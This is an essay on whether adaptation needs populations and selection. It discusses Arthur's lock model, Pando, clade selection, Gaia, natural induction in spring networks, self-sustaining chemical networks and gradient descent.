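An animal need not be trying to maximise anything, even where selection has made its behaviour close to optimal. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers" and not fitness-maximisers. They reasoned that selection can only spread habits and reactions that worked on average for an animal's ancestors, and can't adjust one animal's behaviour to suit its particular situation.

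The human liking for sugar and fat, for example, helped people who were often short of food, and it persists in a shop full of cheap chocolate. Plankton move up and down in the water each day. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that they are mainly responding to light, while the benefit is probably something that goes with the light level, such as avoiding predators. An experimenter can use a lamp to change the light without changing the danger from predators.

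A chess program also only executes instructions, but it makes sense to describe it as trying to win because it calculates where its moves lead, and so can find good moves even in positions nobody has seen before. Taste buds don't calculate how a bar of chocolate will affect the number of someone's grandchildren, so when conditions change, the eater goes on following a rule that suited the old ones. The ecologists' assumption is therefore safest for animals living much as their ancestors did.

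### Adapting to someone else's standard

Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, count a change as adaptive if it contributes to the entity's own efficiency, survival or replication. A rock tumbling down a stream gets smoother, and people may like it better, but the tumbling eventually destroys it, so the change is not adaptive for the rock. By this test, they say, the output of an optimisation algorithm is adaptive only insofar as it benefits us.

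Things often get copied because they benefit us. Wild wheat sows itself by scattering its ripe grain. Farmers could more easily gather the plants that held on to their grain, and they sowed what they had gathered, so a trait that would have been a handicap in the wild spread in the fields. The farmers benefited, and so did the wheat in the only sense it can, by being copied more.

A spam filter is a harder case. Suppose a company trains one by gradient descent, changing its parameters in small steps that reduce its errors on a set of labelled emails. During training, the fall in errors doesn't contribute to the filter's survival, because the training would run to the end either way. Afterwards, the company installs the best-performing version on thousands of machines and deletes the others, so accuracy now contributes to survival and replication. Gabora and Steel's test therefore gives different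 answers for the training run and the series of versions, although the filter's accuracy is the same in both.

Someone who files a blank key to fit a lock decides where to cut, so we naturally say that the person adapted the key. The filter's engineers choose the objective and the training procedure, but they do not decide the value of any one parameter. Training adjusts the parameters in response to the filter's mistakes. The filter adapts by the broad definition because it comes to fit its conditions, although the engineers set the standard it adapts to.

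The source of the standard matters in practice. If the labels are a poor guide to what users want, the filter will fit the labels anyway. If spammers change their methods after training, the filter stays the same until somebody retrains it. The plants in the field can adapt to a change in the weather without anyone noticing it, provided that they still vary.

### Keeping variants for a changed environment

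That condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the field has been dry for so long that all 1,000 plants have deep roots and leave 1.1 offspring each, with the surplus going to new ground. Then the climate turns wet. The deep roots rot, and the plants now leave only 0.8 offspring each. Ordinary plants would leave 1.1, but none remain, so unless a mutation produces one, the 1,000 plants and their descendants die out in about 31 generations.

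If 10 of the 1,000 plants had been ordinary, the population would have fallen to about 73 after 17 generations and then recovered. If 100 had been ordinary, it would never have fallen below about 350. In the dry years, the 10 ordinary plants would have lowered the average number of offspring per plant from 1.1 to 1.099, and the 100 would have lowered it to 1.09. Like insurance, keeping variants has a small disadvantage every year and a large benefit in a bad one.

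But selection does not preserve a variant for its possible future usefulness. An ordinary plant in a dry year leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours, even if it might be useful to the field a century later. When useless variants persist, there is usually another cause. For example, a 2 per cent copying error would have kept 22 per cent of the field ordinary and lowered average fitness by about 2 per cent. The sickle-cell variant persists because one copy of it is useful now, and it would still be present if some future disease made it more useful.

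The difference between optimisation and adaptation matters more when conditions change quickly. Birch cites the theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect selection to reach the best option in the long run only if it keeps favouring the same traits while the population moves slowly from one genetic equilibrium to another. They expect a population in a newly colonised habitat to be still short of that end point. In a changing environment, a population may always be some distance from the current best option, a gap biologists call adaptive lag.

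An optimiser can also prepare for change if someone includes that change in the objective. A seed merchant who thought there was a one in ten chance of a wet climate could calculate the mixture of seeds that does best over both possibilities. But the merchant would have to think of the wet climate first. A varied field might survive a change that nobody had thought of, although the variants that happened to remain in it might equally be useless.

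## Whether one entity can adapt by trial and retention

The baker improves the loaf while working on only one recipe at a time. If a single entity can adapt this way, it disproves the numbers claim, which holds that adaptation needs many individuals existing together. Arthur argues that a single entity can, and that natural selection in a population is one case of a more general process.

### Three conditions that don't mention offspring

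Arthur's recipe applies to any system with features that can take different values. The values at a given moment make up the system's state. The system undergoes cumulative selection if:

1. the values vary randomly over time (variation)
2. some states persist longer than others (differential persistence)
3. the current state is about as persistent as the states just before it (memory).

A change that makes the system's state more persistent lasts longer before another change replaces it, so the system spends most of its time in persistent states. The memory condition excludes blind guessing, in which each state is unrelated to the one before.

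Lewontin's conditions follow if the system is a population and the state is its make-up. In the field of plants, the state is p, the share with deep roots. It varies because the plants do, and it stays close to its previous value if offspring resemble their parents. How long it stays there depends on the fitness advantage s. When s is small, the share takes about

T = ε / (sp(1 − p))

generations to change by a small amount ε. With an advantage of 1 per cent in an evenly divided field, it moves by one percentage point in about four generations.

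The match is less close than Arthur suggests. The formula gives the same persistence when 1 per cent of the plants have deep roots as when 99 per cent do, although adaptation has hardly begun in the first field and is nearly complete in the second. Persistence here measures how slowly the population is changing, while the difference in fitness still determines the direction of the change.

### A lock that keeps its letters

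To show that one entity can find something complex, Arthur uses a lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, that opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* that Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Dawkins's program bred many copies of a string, whereas Arthur spins the wheels of a single lock. In the formulas below, L is the number of letters to find, b is the size of the alphabet, p is the chance that a spinning wheel stops at the right letter (here 1/26), and γ is a constant, about 0.577.

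| Method | Expected number of spins | Time at one spin a second |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | bᴸ | about 10²⁵ years |
| Keep correct letters, in order from the left | L/p − (L − 1) | just under 10 minutes |
| Keep correct letters, in any order | about (ln L + γ)/p | about a minute and a half |

When the letters must come in order, the first takes 26 spins on average. Each of the other 22 takes 25, because the next wheel sometimes already shows the right letter when its turn comes, so the total is 576 spins. When any order will do, every unmatched wheel has a chance to match on each spin, so the early matches come quickly and most of the wait is for the last few. A phrase of a billion letters would take about 800 years in order and about nine minutes in any order.

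A billion guessers making a billion guesses each could expect to find a phrase of only about 12 letters, because the length that blind guessing can reach grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses. A single lock that keeps each correct letter, working in order, finds 12 letters in about 300 spins.

The any-order lock is a weaker example of a search by a single entity, because its 23 wheels search at the same time and each gets its own feedback. One could fairly call the wheels a small population. The in-order lock avoids this problem because only one wheel at a time can make the next advance, apart from the occasional lucky run.

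### What protects the correct letters

The lock succeeds because correct letters stay in place while wrong ones keep changing, a difference Arthur builds into the model. If correct and wrong letters changed equally often, each wheel would show the correct letter a 26th of the time, however slowly it turned. Correct letters can change occasionally, but Arthur calculates that the any-order search breaks down if they change more than about once in 550 spins, which is this model's error threshold.

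A safecracker could find a lock's phrase one letter at a time if each wheel clicked on reaching its letter. A well-made lock gives no sign until the whole phrase is right, so the safecracker can't tell which letters to keep. A baker can change a recipe, have family judge the loaf, and go back to an earlier recipe in a notebook if the change made it worse. An entity with no judge or record can retain good states only if they are physically hard to disturb, like the position of stones at the edge of a road, where traffic rarely moves them.

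In a population, relatives can preserve a trait that one member loses. If a mutation damages one plant's roots, its neighbours still have the working version, and their offspring can replace that plant. A single entity overwrites its old state when it changes, so it needs a record of that state or some way to undo the change.

A single entity may not survive long enough to adapt this way. Arthur notes that the recipe assumes that variation doesn't kill the system. If every spin had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the lock, a single lock would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of surviving the 576 spins it needs. A workshop with 1,000 locks could replace each broken one with a copy of a working one and continue the search.

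The model also has a single peak, and every correct letter is a step towards it. Real paths can be harder, as Arthur illustrates with a word puzzle. A player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be an English word. HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL connect the two, but some pairs of words have no such path. Even when a path exists, the size of the steps matters. The lock would need about two hours if it kept letters only in correct pairs, working from the left, and about 30 years if it kept them only in correct blocks of six, with a final block of five. The Avida populations faced a similar difficulty when the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none of them evolved it.

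Arthur replies that the lock models a narrower question, whether random variation could have reached a known result in a reasonable time. The lock does show that one entity can reach such a result if small steps help and something preserves them. It is harder to establish whether anything in nature meets those conditions without a population. The best-known candidates are a tree, a branch of the tree of life and a planet.

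### Pando

Pando is a quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 40 hectares. Its trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used the quaking aspen to argue that a plant can succeed in evolution by growing and persisting, without producing separate offspring.

Arthur treats the positions of Pando's trunks as its state. New trunks come up and old ones die, and trunks last longer in good soil or out of reach of grazing animals. A new trunk can grow no more than 30 to 40 metres from its parent, so a patch of good soil tends to fill up with trunks. If new trunks could appear anywhere in the grove, they would come up in good soil only by chance, and the patch wouldn't get denser over time.

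But Pando is a single plant only if its trunks aren't counted separately. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, replies to Bouchard that the trunks form a population because they differ, they produce further trunks, and some do this more successfully than others. A set of things that persisted without reproducing would shrink as its members died, and would probably disappear before any of them had accumulated many useful changes. Arthur accepts that Pando alone gives biologists no reason to abandon the standard account. Pando is therefore poor evidence against the numbers claim.

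### Populations without parents

Papale defends only part of the standard account, since he thinks selection needs a population but not lines of parents and offspring. In his view, selection can change the mix of types in a population if the types differ in fitness and each state of the population resembles the last. To produce new adaptations, the population must also replace the members it loses, by whatever means.

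Mathieu Charbonneau's *Populations without Reproduction* (2014) describes a thought experiment in which a researcher synthesises bacteria that can't reproduce, exposes them to a poison and records how many of each type survive. The researcher then synthesises a new batch in the same proportions as the survivors and repeats the test. The most resistant type eventually takes over, even though none of the bacteria reproduce.

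Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, compare these bacteria to a swimmer who looks skilful only because people under the water are moving her arms and legs. The bacteria retain nothing themselves, and the researcher does it for them. That is a good reason not to say the bacteria can evolve, but it doesn't show that retention requires parents, because the laboratory as a whole retains what worked, just as the baker and the notebook do together. A bigger weakness is that the experiment, as Zhang and Li describe it, never adds new types, so it can only find the best type in the first batch.

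Zhang and Li also argue that Papale's test for memory excludes ordinary natural selection. Suppose half a population is black and half white, and each black individual leaves three offspring while each white one leaves one. The next generation is three quarters black. This is plainly natural selection, but the two generations don't look much alike. The example counts against defining memory as resemblance between successive populations, but much less against the underlying idea, since the black individuals' success carries over into the next generation.

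Their strongest point is that nobody has produced a clear biological case in which a complex adaptation, such as an eye, evolved without parents and offspring. They grant that such a case is logically possible and limit their conclusion to biology, so a baker who improves a recipe is not a counterexample. Arthur agrees with them that animals drawing their microbes from a common pool don't meet Lewontin's conditions, but still counts the process as cumulative selection. That part of the dispute is therefore about what to call natural selection.

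### Clades

A clade, such as birds, is an ancestral species together with all its descendants. It can't reproduce, because any species descended from it is by definition part of it. It can only grow, persist or die out. Okasha concluded that clades "do not have what it takes to be units of selection".

Doolittle (2016), in *Making the most of clade selection*, replies that clades can still differ in how long they last because of their traits. Suppose each species has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe. A clade with one species has the same 10 per cent chance, but a clade with 20 has an 88 per cent chance if the species live or die independently. If all 20 lived on one island, a single eruption might kill them all. Doolittle therefore also considers how far apart a clade's species live and how much their ways of life differ.

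Growth can partly substitute for reproduction. Doolittle compares a clade to bacteria under rising doses of an antibiotic. The survivors of each dose must multiply before the next dose because, as with the waxy leaves, the next useful mutation is more likely to appear in a large group that already has the last one. Similarly, a clade that survives a catastrophe can produce new species, some of which may have traits that help in the next catastrophe.

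In Arthur's version, selection acts on the clade's diversity. Arthur says the memory condition holds because a clade remains the same clade however fast it changes. But remaining the same clade doesn't ensure that it stays about as persistent as before, because its persistence depends on how fast its diversity rises and falls.

If Doolittle is right, selection can act on things that don't reproduce. But it would still act on many clades, each of which may contain many species, so his argument doesn't show that one entity can adapt alone.

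### One planet, no offspring

James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed in the 1970s that life and its surroundings form a system, which Lovelock named Gaia, that keeps Earth fit for life. *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat 2023) cites estimates that the sun's output has risen by at least 30 per cent since life began, yet the planet has stayed habitable. Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that natural selection can't have shaped Gaia, because there is only one and it has no daughter planets. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made much the same objection in 2002.

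Luck is a poor explanation for Earth's habitability if keeping a planet habitable is as complex as the phrase. The Milky Way has something like a trillion planets, but Arthur points out that the logarithm applies to planets too. A trillion blind guesses, one for each planet, would find only about eight letters of the phrase. However, nobody knows how many different arrangements would keep a planet habitable.

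Doolittle, a molecular biologist, was an early critic of Gaia who later became sympathetic to it. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, he treats all life as a single clade that outlasted its early rivals. In that sense, Gaia's living part once belonged to a population. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, he still concedes that Gaia doesn't reproduce, and suggests extending Lewontin's recipe to count lasting longer as well as leaving more offspring.

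However, a contest that ended billions of years ago can't explain any regulation that developed after the rivals had gone. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, add that survival alone explains very little. Applied to Gaia, it amounts to little more than the observation that we wouldn't be here if the planet had become uninhabitable. The idea explains more if the survivors also change while they persist. Arthur and Wilkinson see no need to call this process Darwinian. They argue that a theory of Gaia has to be consistent with natural selection but doesn't have to follow from it, just as biologists don't have to derive evolution from particle physics.

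Bourrat treats the planet's parts as the population. When the Price equation covers a single entity, the variance is zero, so the selection term is zero and all the change falls under transmission. Suppose the planet has four regions of equal size, one bright and three dark, and the bright one spreads over one of the dark ones. The bright share of the surface rises from a quarter to a half. The equation attributes this change entirely to transmission when applied to the whole planet, but entirely to selection when applied to the four regions.

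This redescription isn't always available. If a dark region had turned bright by itself, with no region growing at another's expense, there would have been no selection among the regions. Selection inside different regions can also cancel out, leaving the planet unchanged. So whether selection among Gaia's parts produced a given global trait is a question of fact as well as description.

Dawkins doubted that selection among Gaia's parts could produce regulation, because organisms that benefited from regulation without contributing to it would spread. Daisyworld, a 1983 model by Andrew Watson and Lovelock, shows how regulation could arise. White daisies reflect sunlight and cool the planet, while black ones absorb it and warm the planet. White daisies do better when it gets too hot and black ones when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays near what suits them both. But in a version that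 Bourrat describes, black daisies produce white clouds, which cool the planet for them, and the white daisies die out. Bourrat thinks that one cheat is unlikely to wreck a planet with many habitats and several ways of regulating its temperature. That is plausible, but Bourrat accepts that it doesn't follow from the Price equation.

### Starting again from nothing

Another proposal treats Gaia as a single entity that undergoes trials one after another. In sequential selection, life destabilises its environment and largely collapses, a new global ecosystem forms, and this repeats until an ecosystem proves stable.

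Suppose that 99 in 100 new ecosystems last a million years and the other one lasts 100 million. On average, 100 attempts would include 99 million years of short-lived ecosystems and 100 million years of long-lived ones. An observer who arrived at a random time would have about an even chance of finding a long-lived ecosystem, although only one attempt in 100 produces one. The planet would look well adapted, but if every collapse wipes out what came before, each attempt is random and the hundredth is no more likely to succeed than the first.

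*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) therefore distinguishes this process from "sequential selection with memory", in which something survives each collapse. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, suggest three natural stores of this memory: dormant microbes, places where species can survive a bad climate, and genes that pass between unrelated microbes. They expect a planet with such memory to become more diverse and more resilient over time.

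These stores are less selective than the baker's notebook. A microbe survives because it can lie dormant, whether or not it helped to keep the planet stable. If diversity itself makes the global ecosystem more stable, almost anything that survives is useful, and the process can still accumulate improvements. Ecologists have long debated whether diversity has this effect. The microbes, refuges and genes all depend on populations that reproduce in the ordinary way, so even with a memory, Gaia isn't an example of adaptation without populations.

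### Whether successive states form a population

Some philosophers would say that the lock is a population spread over time instead of space, with each spin producing a new individual. Arthur replies that there is one lock, which somebody keeps changing, and that this is enough to explain how it came to open. Selection requires several options, but these can all be states of one object.

Counting successive states as a population would also make the numbers claim trivial. Anything that changes has successive states, so no adaptive process could be a counterexample. The claim is interesting only if it means individuals that exist at the same time. The baker's recipes exist one after another, so last month's doesn't compete with this month's.

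Trying variants one after another has a drawback that the lock model leaves out, because the model assumes a fixed target and error-free tests. If the family likes this Sunday's loaf more than last Sunday's, the new recipe may be better, or the family may have been hungrier. The baker could find out by baking both recipes on the same day, but that would mean making a second loaf.

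## Whether learning and physical systems adapt without selection

The baker and the lock both improve by discarding failures. Some researchers argue that a system can improve without discarding anything. Their examples include networks of springs, self-sustaining sets of chemical reactions, matter that an outside force keeps driving, and neural networks in training. If any of these systems does improve this way, the operating claim is false. An example that also arose without selection or design would refute the origin claim.

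### Springs that give way

Natural induction is the most developed of these proposals. Buckley and colleagues illustrate it with masses and springs because they wanted a system that did not depend on biology.

Suppose springs link three masses, A, B and C, on a smooth table. The springs from A to B and from B to C have a natural length of 10 cm, and the spring from A to C has a natural length of 30 cm. No triangle has sides of 10, 10 and 30, so the springs can't all have their natural length, and physicists call such a system frustrated. If the springs are equally stiff, the masses come to rest in a line with B in the middle, 13.3 cm from each of the others. Each short spring is then stretched by 3.3 cm, and the long one is compressed by 3.3 cm.

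A network's strain energy, V, is the sum of ½k(r − l)² over all its springs, where r is the distance between the two masses a spring connects, l is the spring's natural length, and k is its stiffness. With enough friction, the masses' movement lowers V until no small movement would lower it further, and they stop. A network of hundreds of masses has many possible resting arrangements, some with much less strain than others. Like the ball in the nearest hollow, the masses settle into whichever arrangement their starting positions lead to.

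Real springs are also slightly plastic. If something holds a spring stretched, its natural length slowly grows, and if something holds it compressed, its natural length slowly shrinks. Engineers call this creep, and Buckley and colleagues describe it with the equation

dl/dt = (k/γ)(r − l)

where γ measures how strongly the spring resists a lasting change of length. The natural length moves towards the current length, quickly when the gap is large and slowly when it is small. For example, take a spring with a natural length of 10 cm and a k/γ of 0.01 per second. If something holds it at 12 cm, its natural length will be about 10.2 cm after ten seconds and 11.3 cm after 100. Creep lowers V too, so the masses and the springs follow the same downhill rule at different speeds.

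Natural induction repeats four steps:

1. The masses settle into a resting arrangement.
2. While they rest, each spring's natural length creeps slightly towards its current length.
3. A shock scatters the masses at random but leaves the natural lengths as they were.
4. The masses settle again, in a network that now differs slightly from before.

Without the shocks, the springs would adjust to the first arrangement the masses reached. In a demonstration with 15 masses, the researchers let the springs creep while the masses rested in one arbitrary arrangement. Afterwards, more than 98 per cent of random starts led back to that arrangement. The network had formed a memory of it, even though it was not an especially good arrangement. Creep had relieved the strain there and widened the range of starting points that led to it.

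With repeated shocks, the springs accumulate traces of many arrangements, and the masses can then settle into one with lower energy than any of these. One reason is that low-energy arrangements tend to be easier to reach from a random start in networks built from many pairwise forces. The masses therefore settle into them more often, and the springs creep towards them more.

The other reason is that the network can combine good parts of different arrangements. Suppose a network has 30 separate parts, and each part settles into the better of two arrangements 70 per cent of the time from a random start. All 30 would come out right together only once in about 44,000 tries. But in every part the springs spend most of their time near the better arrangement, so they creep mainly towards it. After enough shocks, the masses can settle with all 30 parts right, even though they have never been in that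 state before. This example is simplified, because the parts of a real network affect one another. Buckley and colleagues call the effect generalisation, because the network goes beyond the arrangements it has already visited.

### How much the network gains

Buckley and colleagues simulated three versions ten times each. They compared the final energy with the energies the masses reach from random starts when no springs creep, which amounts to repeated hill-climbing.

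| Scenario | Springs that set the problem | Springs that creep | Improvement on the average ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | The same ones | Over 3 standard deviations in 8 of 10 runs (median 3.4) |
| 2a | Perfectly elastic springs | A separate, weaker set | Over 3 standard deviations in 8 of 10 runs (average 3.0) |
| 2b | Elastic springs, with masses limited to two positions | A separate set | Over 4 standard deviations in 8 of 10 runs |

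The first scenario had 300 masses, with about 22,000 springs connecting half of all pairs. Creep altered the springs that defined the problem, so the final network's energy couldn't be used as a score. The researchers instead copied each final arrangement into the original network, let it settle there and measured its energy.

The second pair of scenarios separated the problem from the system that learns to solve it, rather like an environment and an organism. In scenario 2a, the creeping springs were a tenth as stiff as the problem springs. After the last shock, they went on creeping until they exerted no force, which left the masses at rest in a good solution to the original problem. Scenario 2b used a version of a standard computer science puzzle, dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

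If the energies followed a bell curve, an ordinary start would do at least 3 standard deviations better than average about once in 740 tries, 3.4 about once in 3,000, and 4 about once in 32,000. An experimenter could therefore match many of these results by restarting the original network thousands of times and keeping the best arrangement. That would be selection, because the experimenter would compare the arrangements and save the best one, whereas the spring network improves without anyone doing either. The researchers didn't compare the network with an evolving population, so their results don't show which would find better solutions.

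Buckley and colleagues also list conditions the network needs. If shocks come too often, the masses spend too little time in good arrangements, and if they come too rarely, the springs adjust to a handful of arrangements that may not be typical. The same happens if the springs creep too fast. The problem to be solved must also suit the network. All the test problems consisted of constraints between pairs, and a network of springs is good at recording which pairs of masses tend to be close together. The researchers say it is easy to construct problems that natural induction can't solve. They haven't yet studied problems with hidden variables, or networks whose masses keep oscillating.

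### Whether this is selection by another name

The shocks supply variation and the spring lengths supply retention, so the open question is whether the network also involves selection. Nothing in it compares arrangements or removes the worse ones. The springs creep towards a bad arrangement by the same rule as towards a good one. The baker would be doing the same if he blended a little of every Sunday's recipe into the standard one, whether or not the family liked the loaf. That would be a poor way to bake, because untested changes often make the bread worse. It works for the network because the masses settle before the springs creep very far, so almost every arrangement that noticeably changes the spring lengths is better than a random one.

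A defender of the operating claim could reply that the arrangements compete for visits. Each visit makes a return more likely, so some arrangements recur more and more often because of their shape, and each recurrence could count as a copy. This description fits arrangements that the masses revisit, but it fits less well when they reach a new one, which has no earlier visits to build on. The defender could then say that the real competition is between possible lengths for each spring. But such a broad notion of selection would also cover growing crystals, and the operating claim would no longer rule anything out.

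The creeping springs in the second pair of scenarios guide the masses towards good solutions to a problem defined by other springs, and they get better at this with experience. The network therefore meets both the broad definition of adaptation and Buckley and colleagues' strict one, but not the one based on natural selection. Futuyma (2017), in *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis*, writes that natural selection "remains the only known cause of increase in fitness". The simulations don't contradict this, because a network under less strain doesn't leave more offspring.

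Natural selection and natural induction could work together. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, suggest that natural selection may sometimes retain adaptations that first arose through natural induction. They argue that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems meet the basic conditions for natural induction. Buckley and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which selection on the connections of a network that controlled an organism's development led to better solutions than selection on each trait separately. They credit natural induction with the improvement, but it seems fairer to credit both processes, since selection was adjusting the connections.

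### Chemical networks that sustain themselves

Gabora and Steel make the bolder claim that a group can adapt with neither variation nor selection. Their model uses self-sustaining networks of reactions. The network or its surroundings supply a catalyst for every reaction, and the network can make all its ingredients from what the surroundings supply. Suppose substances A and B are plentiful. A and B combine to make C with D as the catalyst, and A and C combine to make D with C as the catalyst. Once a little C has formed by chance, the two reactions keep each other going for as long as A and B last.

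Gabora and Steel start with a group of identical networks. One of them encounters a new stimulus and releases a product that benefits it. The product spreads to the others, one of them turns it into a more beneficial version, and the process repeats. No network is born, dies or loses out to a rival. If products spread much faster than new ones appear, every network receives each product before the next one arrives, so differences between the networks never last. Gabora and Steel also prove that the most modifications any product goes through grows at least as fast as √N in a group of N networks that share products, but only roughly as log N in a group that doesn't.

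Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, object that the model assumes every new product is beneficial, so it can't explain why improvements accumulate. They compare it to a model of an epidemic, in which infections spread through a population without making it better adapted. When they allowed for decay and imperfect copying in their own simulation, adaptive changes did not accumulate.

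Gabora and Steel (2024), in *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization*, reply that this simulation contained no self-sustaining networks and so didn't test their theory. They also deny having excluded harmful elements, which they say can enter a network but are less likely to form stable structures in it. In their example, a man decides he is stupid after his wife calls him a moron. His therapist praises his problem-solving and laughs at his jokes, and he forms better beliefs that weaken the bad one.

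The reply is right that a simulation without such networks is a poor test of the theory. But the original model stipulates that each product is beneficial, so Zachar and colleagues' main objection to it still applies. The reply also reintroduces selection. If harmful elements tend to disappear sooner than helpful ones because of their differences, the elements are under selection, even if every network survives. The therapist already knows what is likely to help, so the man's improvement depends partly on outside guidance.

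### Matter driven by outside energy

Light, vibration or an electric field can keep doing work on a collection of particles, which then give off the energy as heat. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, argue that matter driven in this way tends towards arrangements that formed by absorbing and releasing energy reliably. They compare two outcomes that the same starting point could lead to. If the two are equally disordered and equally likely to revert to the start, the odds of the first against the second depend on heat:

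ln(P₁/P₂) = ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Ψ is the average heat released on the way to an outcome, measured relative to the temperature. Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from one occasion to the next, and Δ means the first outcome's value minus the second's.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three places in a row, with an energy barrier on each side. At first, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. Then an outside force rapidly raises and lowers the left-hand place and the barrier beside it together. The particle can hop left easily whenever the barrier is low, and it releases heat as it drops into the lowered place. If the barriers are on average ten times the thermal energy, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right. The chance of hopping back is the same from both sides, so the particle soon becomes much more likely to be on the left.

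In larger systems, an arrangement absorbs more energy if its natural frequencies match the frequency of the driving force. Perunov and colleagues report that the resonance of a simulated chemical mixture shifted to match the driving frequency. They call such changes adaptation and stress that their argument doesn't involve copying or natural selection. For large systems, though, they offer only a plausibility argument based on their simple models.

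A structure that matches the force driving it has a kind of fit, but may not benefit from it. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs energy very well and may shatter because of it. Perunov and colleagues note that a structure that keeps absorbing work has to use the energy to change its shape, which could spoil the match. Self-copying things avoid this problem because they can use the energy to change their surroundings, by making another copy, while keeping the pattern that absorbs energy. This may be why the most striking examples of adaptation are living things.

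Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, mentions prebiotic molecular networks, microbial communities and tumours as systems that persist and behave in structured ways without clear reproduction at the relevant level. Because order without reproduction is common, persistent order is weak evidence of adaptation. Buckley and colleagues apply a stricter test to "least rattling", a related principle that a system keeps rearranging itself until it reaches an arrangement that doesn't trigger further change. They accept that such systems reach order and stability, but say nobody has shown that they find systematically better solutions than simple settling does. The driven particle doesn't pass that test either.

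### Whether gradient descent is selection

Gradient descent is the most practically important candidate for adaptation without selection, since engineers train neural networks with it. Suppose a spam filter has a single parameter, s, and its error is (s − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(s − 3), which is −6 at s = 0, so increasing s would reduce the error. If each step moves s against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, s goes from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, then to 1.46, and continues towards 3. The procedure calculates each new value from the slope, without trying several values and keeping the best.

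Buckley and colleagues say gradient methods do not involve variation and selection at any level, whether connections, neurons or whole networks. Gabora and Steel agree, and give large language models as an example of adaptive change without natural selection or anything equivalent.

Arthur, in contrast, counts stochastic gradient descent, the version that engineers mostly use, as cumulative selection. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, so the steps vary randomly (variation). The steps are larger when the parameters are far from their best values and smaller when they are close, so good settings last longer (differential persistence). The steps are also small overall, so each setting resembles the one before (memory).

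Arthur acknowledges the objection that the slope biases each step towards lower error, whereas selection is supposed to work on variation that isn't aimed at improvement. He answers that including biased search "seems to do little harm", and compares it to selective breeding. But a dog breeder doesn't usually control which mutations a puppy has. The direction of change comes from choosing among the puppies after they are born, whereas gradient descent computes the direction before taking each step. A closer comparison would be a breeder who worked out which genes to edit and then edited them.

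Removing the randomness and the direction of the steps in turn helps to show which one reduces the filter's error. If the filter uses all the training data at every step, nothing varies at random and Arthur's first condition fails, but the error still falls. If the steps stay random but lose their direction, the filter changes without steadily improving. In a model with a million parameters, only about 0.08 per cent of the length of an average random step lies along the direction of steepest improvement, and the step is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. Trial and error could still make progress by undoing the bad steps, but it would need some way to identify them.

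Persistence has a problem here similar to the one it had with the plants. The slope is zero at the bottom of a valley and also at the top of a hill, where the error is higher than anywhere nearby, so small steps don't distinguish the best settings from the worst. Arthur could fairly reply that a filter won't stay on a hilltop for long, but once nudged slightly, it moves away because the slope points downhill.

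The two sides therefore agree about how gradient descent works but disagree about whether directed variation counts. Buckley and colleagues have the better reason for saying it doesn't. They point out that a theory of selection is meant to explain adaptation without relying on changes that already tend towards improvement. If such changes count, a ball rolling down a bumpy hill may be undergoing selection too.

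However, Campbell's word "blind" allows for degrees. The slope shows which small change would reduce the error on the emails in the sample, so the step isn't blind about those emails, though it can still be blind about next month's spam.

Gradient descent is therefore a good counterexample to the operating claim if adaptation means coming to fit conditions. It serves Buckley and colleagues less well, because following a slope on fixed data is the kind of hill-climbing that their strict definition excludes. They also say that learning alone isn't enough to show an improvement in problem-solving ability. Gabora and Steel have a similar difficulty, since they earlier said that an optimisation algorithm's results are adaptive only insofar as they benefit us.

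### Bayes' rule and the share equation

There is another way to argue that learning is selection, which starts from mathematics. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis h and new data d, it is

new P(h) = P(h) × P(d | h) / P(d)

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the average likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by P(h). In a population, a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule is the same formula, with hypotheses in place of types and likelihoods in place of fitness.

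Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a coin is biased so that it lands heads 55 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that it is fair. The coin lands heads. The new probability that it is biased is

0.1 × 0.55 / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.055 / 0.505 = 10.9 per cent

The deep-rooted plants also went from 10 to 10.9 per cent in one generation. The figures match because 0.55 is 10 per cent more than 0.5, just as 1.1 offspring is 10 per cent more than 1. About 23 heads in a row would raise the probability that the coin is biased to a half, and the plants needed the same number of generations to reach that share. A tail would lower the probability from 10 to 9.1 per cent, just as a wet year would lower the plants' share if they left only 0.9 offspring each. Even if the coin is biased, it lands tails 45 per cent of the time, so the probability would typically take about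 440 tosses to reach a half.

Computer scientists use a similar method, called multiplicative weights, to choose repeatedly among several options. After every round, the method multiplies each option's weight by 1 plus a small constant times that option's payoff, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With a constant of 0.1, and payoffs of 1 for deep roots and 0 for ordinary ones, this update is again the share equation.

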